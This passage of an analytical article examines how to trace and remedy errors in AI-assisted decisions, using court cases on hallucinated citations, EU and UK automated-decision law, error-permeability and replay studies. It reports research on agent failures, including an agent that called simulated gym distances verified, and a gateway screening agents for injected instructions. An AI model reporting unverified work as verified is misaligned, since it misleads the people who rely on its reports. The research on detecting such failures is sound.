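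Imagine that the claims agency sends difficult cases to a panel of three reviewers, one of whom had already approved the refusal now under review. All three vote to uphold it. If they discussed the case first, the reasoning in *Williams* suggests the agency should hear it again with a different third member. If each reviewer voted without discussing the case or seeing the other votes, the agency could discard the compromised vote and still have two valid votes for refusal. If the vote had instead been two to one, with the compromised reviewer in the majority, discarding her vote would leave a tie, and the agency would need a replacement reviewer.

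Separate voting solves only the problem of measuring influence. A claimant may still reasonably object that one of her judges had a stake in the answer, and the Court in *Williams* cared about this too. A panel of AI models is easier to investigate. Models that see each other's answers can influence each other, but an agency that has kept the inputs can run the panel again without the faulty model, which is impossible with judges.

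*Williams* is a limited guide to ordinary review because it concerns a serious risk of bias and would not cover a panel member who merely overlooked a payslip. US constitutional law is also more tolerant of agencies than of courts. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to presume that a board is biased merely because it both investigates and decides a case. An agency that lets reviewers hear appeals against their own decisions may be acting lawfully, but a reviewer who has already approved a refusal still has a reason to find that she was right.

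### Court decisions that contained invented material

Generative AI systems sometimes make up facts and legal cases, errors usually called hallucinations. Courts have punished many lawyers for filing such material. The right remedy is harder to determine when a judge has included it in a decision, because a court must then choose between correcting the text and reopening the case.

The most detailed ruling so far is *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, which the Fifth Circuit decided on 22 October 2026. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the Fifth Circuit found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who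 had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who, in the court's words, "may not even exist".

The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order without explanation, removed the original from public access and called the inaccuracies "clerical". In August 2025 he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, and that order still cited a case that does not exist, according to passages of the opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

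Wingate explained what had happened only in October 2025, after a US senator asked about the use of AI. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the first order. According to Wingate's account, quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools, but the court published this one before any of this review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". A skipped review could explain the first order but not the second, because by then everyone involved knew the text needed checking.

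MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers before the hearing to be ready to discuss moving the case to another judge, "especially in light of the use of AI". *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question is close to the *Kotteakos* test.

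Wingate had maintained that the invented material had no bearing on his reasoning. In the written opinion, the majority objected that he had never explained why he included it if it was irrelevant, or why the order was still justified once he had taken it out. In effect, they expected him to show that the decision could stand without the false material.

The injunction also had legal faults unrelated to AI. *Moody*, a Supreme Court case on free speech challenges, requires a court to determine everything a law covers and then compare its unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The majority complained that Wingate had dismissed this framework as a "supposed" formality (Stieber, 2026, *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*). The Fifth Circuit would very probably have set the injunction aside for this reason even if every citation had been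 real. If so, the AI errors were not a but-for cause of that part of the result.

They probably mattered more to the choice of a new judge. The extracts in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show that the majority considered whether Wingate could put his earlier findings aside, whether sending the case back to him would harm public respect for the courts, and how much work a new judge would have to repeat. The majority thought that a judge embarrassed by hallucinations and mistakes of law would be tempted to prove he had been right. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court similarly feared that a former prosecutor would be "psychologically wedded" to his earlier position.

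The ruling's authority on AI errors is limited. Two of the panel's three judges supported the criticism of Wingate's use of AI. The third, Judge Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which set the injunction aside and ordered the reassignment. The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. The Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing.

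In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The order, which had apparently been prepared by the husband's lawyer, refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce. The appeal court sent her request back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. It did not first decide whether the trial judge would have refused the request anyway based on real cases. In that respect, the court treated the error much as it would a structural one, although it did not establish a general rule for invented citations.

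A California appeal court reached the opposite result in March 2026, upholding an order that cited two invented cases. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a dispute between former spouses about visits to their dog, Kyra. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* traces one of the invented cases to a Reddit article about pet custody. Munoz cited the case in a sworn statement, and Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that it was fictional. The trial court refused to order visits and asked the same lawyer to write up the ruling. He included both invented cases, and the court approved his text.

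Torres challenged the citations only after he had appealed. The appeal court held that he had forfeited the objection, because his own lawyer had missed the error and then put it in the proposed order. The trial court's decision therefore stood, and the appeal court did not need to determine whether the invented cases had affected it. They may not have, since the order also found that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited her in the past year, and it cited neither case for that finding.

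Who drafted each order helps reconcile the Georgia and California rulings. In Georgia, the winning side's lawyer had written the invented cases into the order, and his opponent complained about them on appeal. In California, the side that complained was the one whose own lawyer had written them in. The courts were mostly deciding who should bear the consequences of a failed check, as the Supreme Court did in *Weaver*. This gives a claimant who discovers an invented fact in an agency's decision a reason to object as soon as she can.

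*Torres Campos* also shows how people can mistake an unchecked text for a checked one. Munoz's lawyer later cited the invented case to the appeal court. She explained that she had assumed someone had vetted it because it was in the trial court's official record, but the trial court had only approved what the other side's lawyer wrote.

### A proposed threshold for AI errors

Aidid (2026), in *Harmless AI Error*, argues that the ordinary harmless error rule is poorly suited to AI errors in criminal cases. AI systems reach their outputs by methods so unlike human reasoning that courts may find the errors hard to predict or even detect. Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold" based on arbitrariness. Courts would still apply the ordinary test to errors below the threshold, but would examine those above it more strictly, much as they do structural errors.

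The proposal would work best for errors like those in Wingate's first order. A witness who does not exist has no place in a judgment, and it makes little sense to ask how much she influenced the judge. The proposal could also cover a risk score that changes between runs even though nothing in the file has changed. A defendant who received the higher score by chance might be unable to prove that the lower one would have led to a different sentence, but he has good reason to object to a decision that depended on luck.

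A rule against arbitrary decisions would be less useful against errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the agency's AI system treats every part-time salary as a full-time one. The mistake is consistent and an engineer could explain it, so it may not count as arbitrary, although it could affect hundreds of claims. Courts have sometimes been more concerned about patterns than about isolated slips. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because nobody had updated a database to show that his warrant had been cancelled months earlier. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process*, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction partly because it did not consider the mistake systematic. The post raises the question of how the justices could be sure, since judges normally see one case at a time and don't test whole systems.

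A strict rule would reopen some decisions that the error did not change, and this drawback matters most in a criminal court. A benefits agency might save little work by using an ordinary prejudice test, which would reopen only the decisions that an invented fact could have changed. Someone would have to study each file and estimate what would have happened without the invented fact, which could take as long as deciding the claim again.

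A stricter rule for AI errors would also require a court to know that AI caused the error. In *Torres Campos*, nobody established whether a person or AI invented the case in the Reddit article. The order would have been equally unsound either way, but the rule would treat the two possibilities differently. It would also give organisations a reason to conceal their use of AI. Wingate's admission came three months after his order. A threshold for all arbitrary errors, whatever their origin, would avoid these problems, but it would be a much larger change to the law.

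### Laws that require a real human decision

The best-known requirement for human involvement is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

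An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every case, according to guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision. She should also consider all the relevant data.

The 9,060 unflagged decisions in the claims example are plainly automated, so the agency would need to rely on one of the exceptions. The reviewer changes 383 of the other 940, or about 41%, so it would be hard to argue that she simply approves the system's decisions. But the agency could not use her review of those 940 to defend the decisions on claims she never sees.

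The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) prevents organisations from avoiding the rule by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued that the banks decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. If only the bank's final step had counted as a decision, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

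In two rulings of April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what reviewers had done. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that the decisions were not solely automated, since employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. In the other ruling, the court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had also made automated decisions, including through its fraud probability scores.

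The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the idea of a real review into legislation. It replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The new articles generally permit automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health.

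US rules also protect human judgement in some fields. *System Errors and Due Process* notes that federal regulations that took effect in 2024 bar insurers from relying only on AI to decide whether to cover care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance scheme for older people.

Under the GDPR, a person can establish a breach of Article 22 without proving that a human would have decided differently. A loan refusal can breach it even if every competent banker would have refused the loan. In this respect the breach resembles a structural error, and for similar reasons. Article 22 partly protects the chance to be heard by someone who can respond, and it is often impossible to know what a review that never took place would have found. The result matters again when someone claims compensation, because the GDPR compensates only damage caused by a breach.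 A person whose loan application was hopeless would struggle to prove that she lost money, although she could claim for other kinds of harm.

### When an AI system "materially influences" a decision

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act concerns an AI system's influence on a decision, rather than a human reviewer's influence on an automated proposal. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, and normally classifies systems for these uses as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome.

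The article gives four situations in which the exemption can apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
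- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a document.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people.

The system that drafts the agency's decisions would easily fail this test, because most of its drafts become final unchanged. The automated checker also affects the outcome, even though it doesn't propose whether to grant the claim. A draft it doesn't flag goes straight to the claimant, while a wrong draft it flags has a 75% chance of correction. The agency might describe the checker as a sorting tool, but that argument would be stronger if the reviewer read every draft and the checker only determined the order.

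A provider has to apply the test to the system's intended use, before anyone knows whether a given flag changed a given decision. The test also differs from the tests for prejudice because a system can materially influence decisions by improving them. The agency's checker influences outcomes both by helping to correct 360 wrong drafts and by exposing 23 correct ones to the reviewer's mistakes.

An organisation may want to claim both that its human review is meaningful and that its AI system has no material influence on decisions, but evidence for the first claim does not prove the second. A conscientious reviewer with full authority may read the file carefully and still be influenced by the system's draft. Her review could be enough to take the decision outside Article 22 while the system remains high-risk under the AI Act. Both claims can be true if, for example, the system only translates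 documents for an official who decides every case herself.

### Records that show whether a review was real

Most of these rules depend on facts about the reviewer that a final decision does not reveal. Uber's problem in Amsterdam was partly one of evidence, since it could not show what its employees knew or did. An agency that wants to prove that its reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree should be able to produce the following:

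- The times at which she opened the file, looked at each document and gave her decision, together with the number of cases she had to complete that day. If she approved 60 files in an hour, she can't have read them.
- The exact version of the draft, score and supporting documents that she saw, including any warnings about the system's limits. A document that was in the agency's archive but not on her screen could not have informed her.
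- Her training and her knowledge of the type of claim, as well as any contact she had with the claimant.
- A written rule that allows her to change the decision without asking permission, and examples of changes that took effect. If a manager must approve each disagreement but not each agreement, her authority is weaker than it looks.
- Her reasons, preferably with a provisional view that she recorded before she saw the AI system's proposal.
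- The consequences for reviewers who disagree often, such as missed targets or poor appraisals.

It is also useful to know how often she disagrees, but a low rate may only mean that the drafts are good.

Some records prove that a particular check took place. After the failure in his chambers, Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently and attach a printed copy of each cited case from the legal database Westlaw. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, so a missing printout would reveal the error before publication, whereas a ticked box marked "citations checked" would not.

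Organisations also need to keep the versions they have replaced. When Wingate took his first order off the public docket, the Fifth Circuit could read it only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. The judges described themselves as "lucky". A claimant challenging a decision may not have a copy, and without the original draft nobody can tell which errors the reviewer saw, corrected or added.

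## Tracing whether an error can reach the final decision

Once an organisation has records of what each stage received and did, it can check whether an error had any route to the final decision. If there was no route, the error did not change the result, and nobody has to guess what a proper review would have found. If there was one, the next step is to estimate how often errors of that kind reach the final decision.

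### Following an error through the stages

Tracing an error takes five steps:

1. Draw every stage between the AI system's draft and the final decision, including appeals and the software that routes cases or sends letters.
2. Next to each stage, write down what information it receives and what it can change.
3. Find the stage where the error entered. This is the earliest stage with a wrong output that its inputs do not explain.
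4. Follow the wrong output to every later stage that used it, and from there to the final decision.
5. Mark the places where a path stops, which may be a threshold, a later check or an output that nobody uses.

Suppose the agency's checker misreads a payslip and gives a correct draft a suspicion score that is too high. The agency flags drafts that score 0.6 or more. If the mistake raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5, it has no effect, because the draft stays below the threshold. If it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7, the draft goes to the reviewer, who will probably approve it. The checker also writes a comment about the payslip, but it cannot mislead the reviewer if her screen does not show comments.

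The diagram should come from records of real cases, because design documents can be wrong. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway they had built to screen AI agents' requests to other software for malicious instructions. They recorded what each stage did with 25,000 prompts and found ten differences from the documentation. One rule was supposed to let a late stage clear suspicious inputs under certain conditions, so a diagram based on the documentation alone would have included that path. But in the recorded run, the rule cleared none of the 7,453 inputs that reached that stage.

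An open path shows only that the error could have changed the decision. If the diagram is complete and every path is closed, the error cannot have changed it. But some paths are easy to overlook when drawing the diagram. For example, false alarms lengthen the reviewer's queue, so a mistake about one claimant may lead her to hurry through another claimant's file.

Often the organisation knows only that the decision was wrong and has to work backwards. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) automates this for groups of AI agents that work on a task together. The method finds the step where the failure became visible, then traces back through the earlier steps that supplied its information. A language model reads those steps in time order and labels each deviation as introduced, passed on, transformed or corrected.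 These labels separate the source of an error from later steps that repeated it and from mistakes that were later corrected. The method looks separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action.

Finally, a model judges which of up to four candidate steps was the decisive error, meaning one whose correction alone would have made the wrong result right. If several steps qualify, the method aims to pick the earliest. Liao and colleagues do not rerun the task with the correction in place, so the model's judgment is a prediction. Replay can test it by restoring a recorded case and changing one step.

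### What the log has to contain

A list of events in time order is not enough for tracing. If the reviewer opened a file after the checker had finished, she may still never have seen its flag. The log must connect each output to the stages that used it. For every stage, it should therefore also include:

- the claim number and the person or software version that handled the claim;
- the source of each item in the input, so that a salary in the draft leads back to a particular payslip;
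- the full output, including scores too low to trigger a flag, and the threshold in force that day;
- who or what received the output;
- every change to the proposal, with the old and the new value;
- the response to each flag, and whether it corrected the wrong item or only something that depended on it.

The agency also needs the letter it sent and the result of any appeal. It needs the checker's low scores too, which are easy to forget because they seem to have no consequences. Without them, nobody can tell whether a wrong draft scored just below the threshold for flagging or far below it.

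### Error permeability

Engineers faced the same problem with software long before language models. In 2001, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, defined error permeability as the probability that an error appears in a stage's output, given that there is an error in its input:

P = Pr(error in the output | error in the input)

A value of 0 means the stage stops every such error, and 1 means it lets all of them through. The measure does not depend on how often errors arrive, so an agency can estimate it without knowing how many of its drafts are wrong. A stage with several inputs and outputs has a separate value for each input-output pair.

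Hiller and colleagues measured permeability in software that helps stop aircraft on short runways by braking a cable. They flipped single bits in the signals between the software's modules, 4,000 times for each input signal, and compared each run with one that had no added errors. They estimated permeability as the share of flips that altered an output.

The chance that an error travels along a single path is the product of the probabilities at each step. In the aircraft system, an error in the reading from a rotation sensor reached the pulse count with probability 0.480. Errors passed from the pulse count to the target pressure with probability 0.477, from there to the adjusted pressure with probability 0.884, and from there to the valve with probability 0.860. An error in the sensor reading therefore has about a 17% chance (0.174) of reaching the valve by this path. This assumes that each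 module responds to errors from the previous module as it did to the errors the researchers inserted.

The same sensor error can also reach the valve through a variable that records the aircraft's progress along the runway. The product for that path is 0.132. Adding it to the first path's 0.174 gives 0.306, but this total is correct only if no error takes both paths. If every error on the second path also takes the first, the total is 0.174. Some overlap is likely, because both paths start with the same pulse count and end with the same two modules.

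Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *EPIC*, their follow-up paper of 2004, combined parallel paths with a different formula. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the products for the separate paths, the combined value is:

1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…

The result for these two paths is 0.283. It is a true probability only if the paths are independent. The researchers wrote that independence "can rarely be assumed", so they used such values only to rank signals. They also noted that a module may react differently when several of its inputs are wrong at once.

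An error may still do damage when permeability is zero, because it can remain inside the stage without showing in the output. A reviewer might correct the salary in a letter but leave the wrong figure in the claimant's file, where it could affect next year's claim.

Researchers now run similar tests on systems built from language models. *Sherlock* (2025) describes inserting an error at one step of a workflow, rerunning the later steps and averaging the change in final accuracy. This measures the effect on the final result directly, without combining separate paths. For *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), researchers made one small edit, such as changing a date or a quantity, and had a separate judge compare the final answer with a reference answer. An agency could do the same with copies of old claims.

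Later steps sometimes correct earlier errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes experiments with random faults in models' stored weights, in which some agents recovered from the corrupted outputs and still completed their tasks correctly.

### The probabilities in the claims example

In the claims example, a wrong draft can reach the claimant by two paths. The checker misses 40% of wrong drafts, which go straight to the claimant. It flags the other 60%, and the reviewer approves a quarter of those, so another 15% of all wrong drafts get through. No draft takes both paths, so the percentages can be added, and 55% of wrong drafts become wrong decisions. This matches the 440 in the original table.

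The effect of the checker's 320 misses depends on what the reviewer would have done with those drafts. She corrected 75% of the wrong drafts that reached her. If the missed drafts are as easy to correct as the flagged ones, she would have corrected 240 of the 320, so a miss changes the final decision with probability 0.75. A false alarm changes it with probability 0.05, because she wrongly changed only 23 of the 460 correct drafts that the checker flagged. A miss is therefore about 15 times as likely as a false alarm to change the decision.

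Suppose appeals reverse 20% of wrong refusals. The other 80% stand, so the effect of a miss on a refusal falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Appeals do not reduce the effect when the agency wrongly grants a claim, because the claimant has no reason to appeal.

| Review error | Probability that it changes the decision, before any appeal | The same after appeals, if the wrong decision is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
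| Checker misses a wrong draft | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Checker flags a correct draft | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reviewer approves a wrong draft | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reviewer changes a correct draft | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The weakest assumption is that missed drafts are as easy to correct as flagged ones. The checker probably catches the obvious mistakes and misses the subtle ones, which a person is also more likely to overlook. If the reviewer could correct only 40% of the missed drafts, a miss would change the decision with probability 0.4, or 0.32 for a refusal after appeals. Missed drafts could also be easier to correct, since a checker that can't read handwriting might miss mistakes that any person would notice. Hiller and colleagues warned that permeability depends on the type of error and on the workload, and both may differ here. If the checker had flagged all 320 missed drafts, the reviewer would have had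 1,260 files to read instead of 940.

The agency could check this assumption by giving the reviewer a random sample of wrong drafts that the checker missed, marked as if the checker had flagged them. Until it does, 0.75 is a working figure that doesn't establish anything about a particular claimant.

The calculation for appeals has a similar weakness because it assumes that appeals are equally likely to succeed whether or not the reviewer would have corrected the draft. If all the successful appeals concern refusals she would have corrected, the effect of a miss is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. If they all concern refusals she would have approved, the effect stays at 0.75. The first case is more plausible, since a mistake that is obvious to the reviewer is likely to be obvious to the appeal body too.

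### Replacing one stage's output with correct answers

Permeability describes what happens to an error after it occurs. To measure how much all of a stage's errors together reduce final accuracy, an organisation can use component substitution. It replaces that stage's output with correct answers, runs the later stages and measures the gain in final accuracy.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to an image-captioning system. The system's first component listed the things visible in an image. The second used that list, without access to the image, to write possible captions, and the third chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, and other workers judged the final captions.

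| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of things in the image | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the choice of caption, but correcting the third component, which chose the caption, had the largest effect. This was partly because no later component could undo those corrections, so it does not mean that the third component made the most mistakes. The corrections were also limited because, for about a fifth of the images, the workers found no suitable caption among the ten they could choose from.

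Some corrections made the result worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. In one case, workers removed the word "computer" from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The second component rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead.

In the claims example, a checker with perfect flags would send the reviewer all 800 wrong drafts and no correct ones. If she corrected 75% of them, 200 wrong decisions would remain instead of 463, and final accuracy would rise from 95.4% to 98.0%. With the existing checker and a perfect reviewer, 320 wrong decisions would remain and accuracy would be 96.8%. The agency would gain more from better flags than from better review, although this again assumes that the missed drafts are no harder to correct than the flagged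 ones.

Made separately, the two improvements would remove 263 and 143 wrong decisions, a total of 406, but making both would remove all 463. The total of 406 leaves out 80 drafts that needed both a flag and a better reviewer, and it includes the 23 spoilt drafts twice because either improvement alone would have saved them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) therefore cautions that a gain from correcting one stage does not show that the stage was the only root cause.

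Switching a stage off is a less reliable test, because the result depends on what happens to the cases it would have handled. If the agency removed its reviewer and sent out the flagged drafts unchanged, 800 decisions would be wrong, but there might be far fewer wrong decisions if it held those drafts until someone else could decide them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that switching off one stage of their gateway changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they did it.

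They got a clearer answer by leaving the stage in place and fixing its verdict in advance. This showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 of the 25,000 outcomes. All 152 inputs were attacks, so clearing any of them would have been a mistake. With so few outcomes to change, a much stronger classifier in the same position hardly improved the system. Similarly, the reviewer in the claims example can improve at most 480 decisions, however good she is, because the other wrong drafts never reach her.

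Component substitution also does not show which practical repair will work. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied customer service agents with four modules. They replaced each module's output with a stronger model's answer and reran the later modules. In all three agents, the largest improvement came from correcting the router, the module that chooses which tool to use. But adding examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions made two of the agents worse and barely changed the third.

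Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. Their experiments do not establish this, and a language model scored the results. People could adapt in a similar way. If the checker often misreads payslips, the reviewer may have learned to ignore its payslip flags. When the agency corrects the fault without telling her, she will keep ignoring them.

### Errors that someone noticed but nobody removed

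A diagram may show a check in the right place even though the check does nothing to stop the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents shared a task. They had a language model read each run in full and record where the error entered, how it spread, whether anyone noticed it and what they did next.

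In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 others, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a separate verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). A response followed in 34 runs, including a few with no clear flag, and was usually a new plan or another attempt. No response removed the error completely, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so restoring the agents to an earlier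 state would only have repeated it.

A claims process can fail in the same way. Suppose a reviewer notices that a refusal letter gives an implausible salary and asks the AI system for a new draft. The system rewrites the letter but takes the salary from the same wrong entry. The log shows a flag, a response and a second draft, so the check looks successful. Someone has to compare the salaries in the two drafts to see that it failed.

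These figures do not show how often detection works in general, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fully corrected its error might have succeeded, which would have excluded it from the sample. The language model's annotations are also uncertain, because no people independently annotated the same runs for comparison. For 88 runs, the researchers could compare the step where the model said the error began with an existing human label for the decisive step. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, but they can differ even if both are correct, because an error can enter before the decisive step.

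The runs came from two public collections published in 2025, so newer systems may behave differently. The researchers also selected the runs in batches, not at random. Neither collection includes human reviewers, so the 72% and 31% cannot be used as rates for an agency where people check the drafts.

One finding came from a text search of one collection rather than from the language model's judgement. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. A diagram that showed only the agents as stages would have had no stage to which this error could be assigned.

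## Re-running a single case with the error corrected

If an error could have affected the final decision, an organisation can find out whether it did by correcting the error and re-running the process from that point. Researchers who study AI agents have developed this method furthest, because they can restore software to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human reviewer who has already seen the file.

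### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition of a decisive error for groups of AI agents that take turns working on a task. They write τ for the record of a run, which lists every state of the task and every action. The result Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, let the run continue, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if:

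Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Correcting a decisive error turns a failed run into a successful one. If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the main cause.

The but-for test covers more cases than the definition of a decisive error, which applies only to failed runs. The test also applies when a review error turned a wrong decision into a right one, and it gives no priority to the earliest of several causes.

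A more important difference is that the but-for test lets the later stages run as they really would have after the correction, while the definition has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose an AI agent misspells a claimant's street and then uses the wrong salary. If every action after the first mistake becomes correct, fixing the street name also fixes the salary, and the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they describe looking for the most severe mistakes. An agency can avoid the problem by correcting one step and letting the process continue without further help.

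Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the failures in their dataset, so their labels for the decisive step in each failure are predictions. Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

### Replay and placebo replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, carried out the reruns. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which an AI agent handles tasks by reading documents, issuing refunds and sending emails. They call this agent the worker. A program compares the final state of the system with the expected one, down to the cent for refunds. When a run fails, another model reads the full record, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The test of that proposal has five steps:

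1. Restore the system to its exact state before the chosen step. The software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte.
2. Carry out the replacement action instead of the original one.
3. Let the same worker continue on its own until it finishes, and check the result. Do this five times from the same point.
4. Run a placebo replay, which restores the same state but repeats the original action. Do this five times as well.
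5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the correction.

Canale and Soulis call the difference causal repair. For a replacement action a′ at step t, where the worker originally took action aₜ, the formula is:

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here k = 5 is the number of runs of each kind, and Yⱼ is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The result is usually given in percentage points. A score of +100 means that every corrected run succeeded and every original run failed, and a negative score means that the proposed correction lowered the success rate. A score of 0 means that the correction had no net effect, either because it changed no outcomes or because it fixed as many runs as it broke.

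The placebo is necessary because a language model can act differently each time it runs. The worker might have succeeded on the second attempt even with no correction, and without the placebo that success would be credited to the diagnosis.

The replacement must also be an action rather than advice. The test discards or shortens any free text in it, so the diagnosing model can't use it to give the worker instructions. The same precaution makes sense in a benefits agency. If someone corrects a salary in an old claim and also adds a note for the next stage to check salaries carefully, the rerun tests both the correction and the note. The agency would also have to use a copy of its system that cannot send letters or make payments.

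### A late-delivery claim

In one simulated case, a customer asked for compensation for late deliveries. The worker issued several refunds, emailed the customer and finished after 44 steps. The run failed because the email was missing or lacked required content. Thirteen models each proposed a correction.

| Proposed correction | Models | Successes after correction | Successes in placebo | Causal repair |
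|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last proposal came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. The check had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so €2.66 was apparently the right amount. The proposed correction introduced a new error, which the worker could not undo because refunds in this system are irreversible.

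Steps 42 and 43 are adjacent, but their placebos had different success rates. A placebo replay from step 43 resends the original, inadequate email, while one from step 42 repeats only the refund, and the worker then writes a new email, which may be better. Chance may also explain part of the gap. Even so, the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction. If Canale and Soulis had compared the corrected email with the placebo from step 42, its score would have been +40 instead of +80.

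The better correction at step 34 worked in three runs out of five, but the formal definition covers only corrections that always succeed or always fail. Whether step 34 contains the earliest decisive error therefore depends on how often a correction has to work, just as the legal tests depend on how likely a different result must be.

### What five runs can establish

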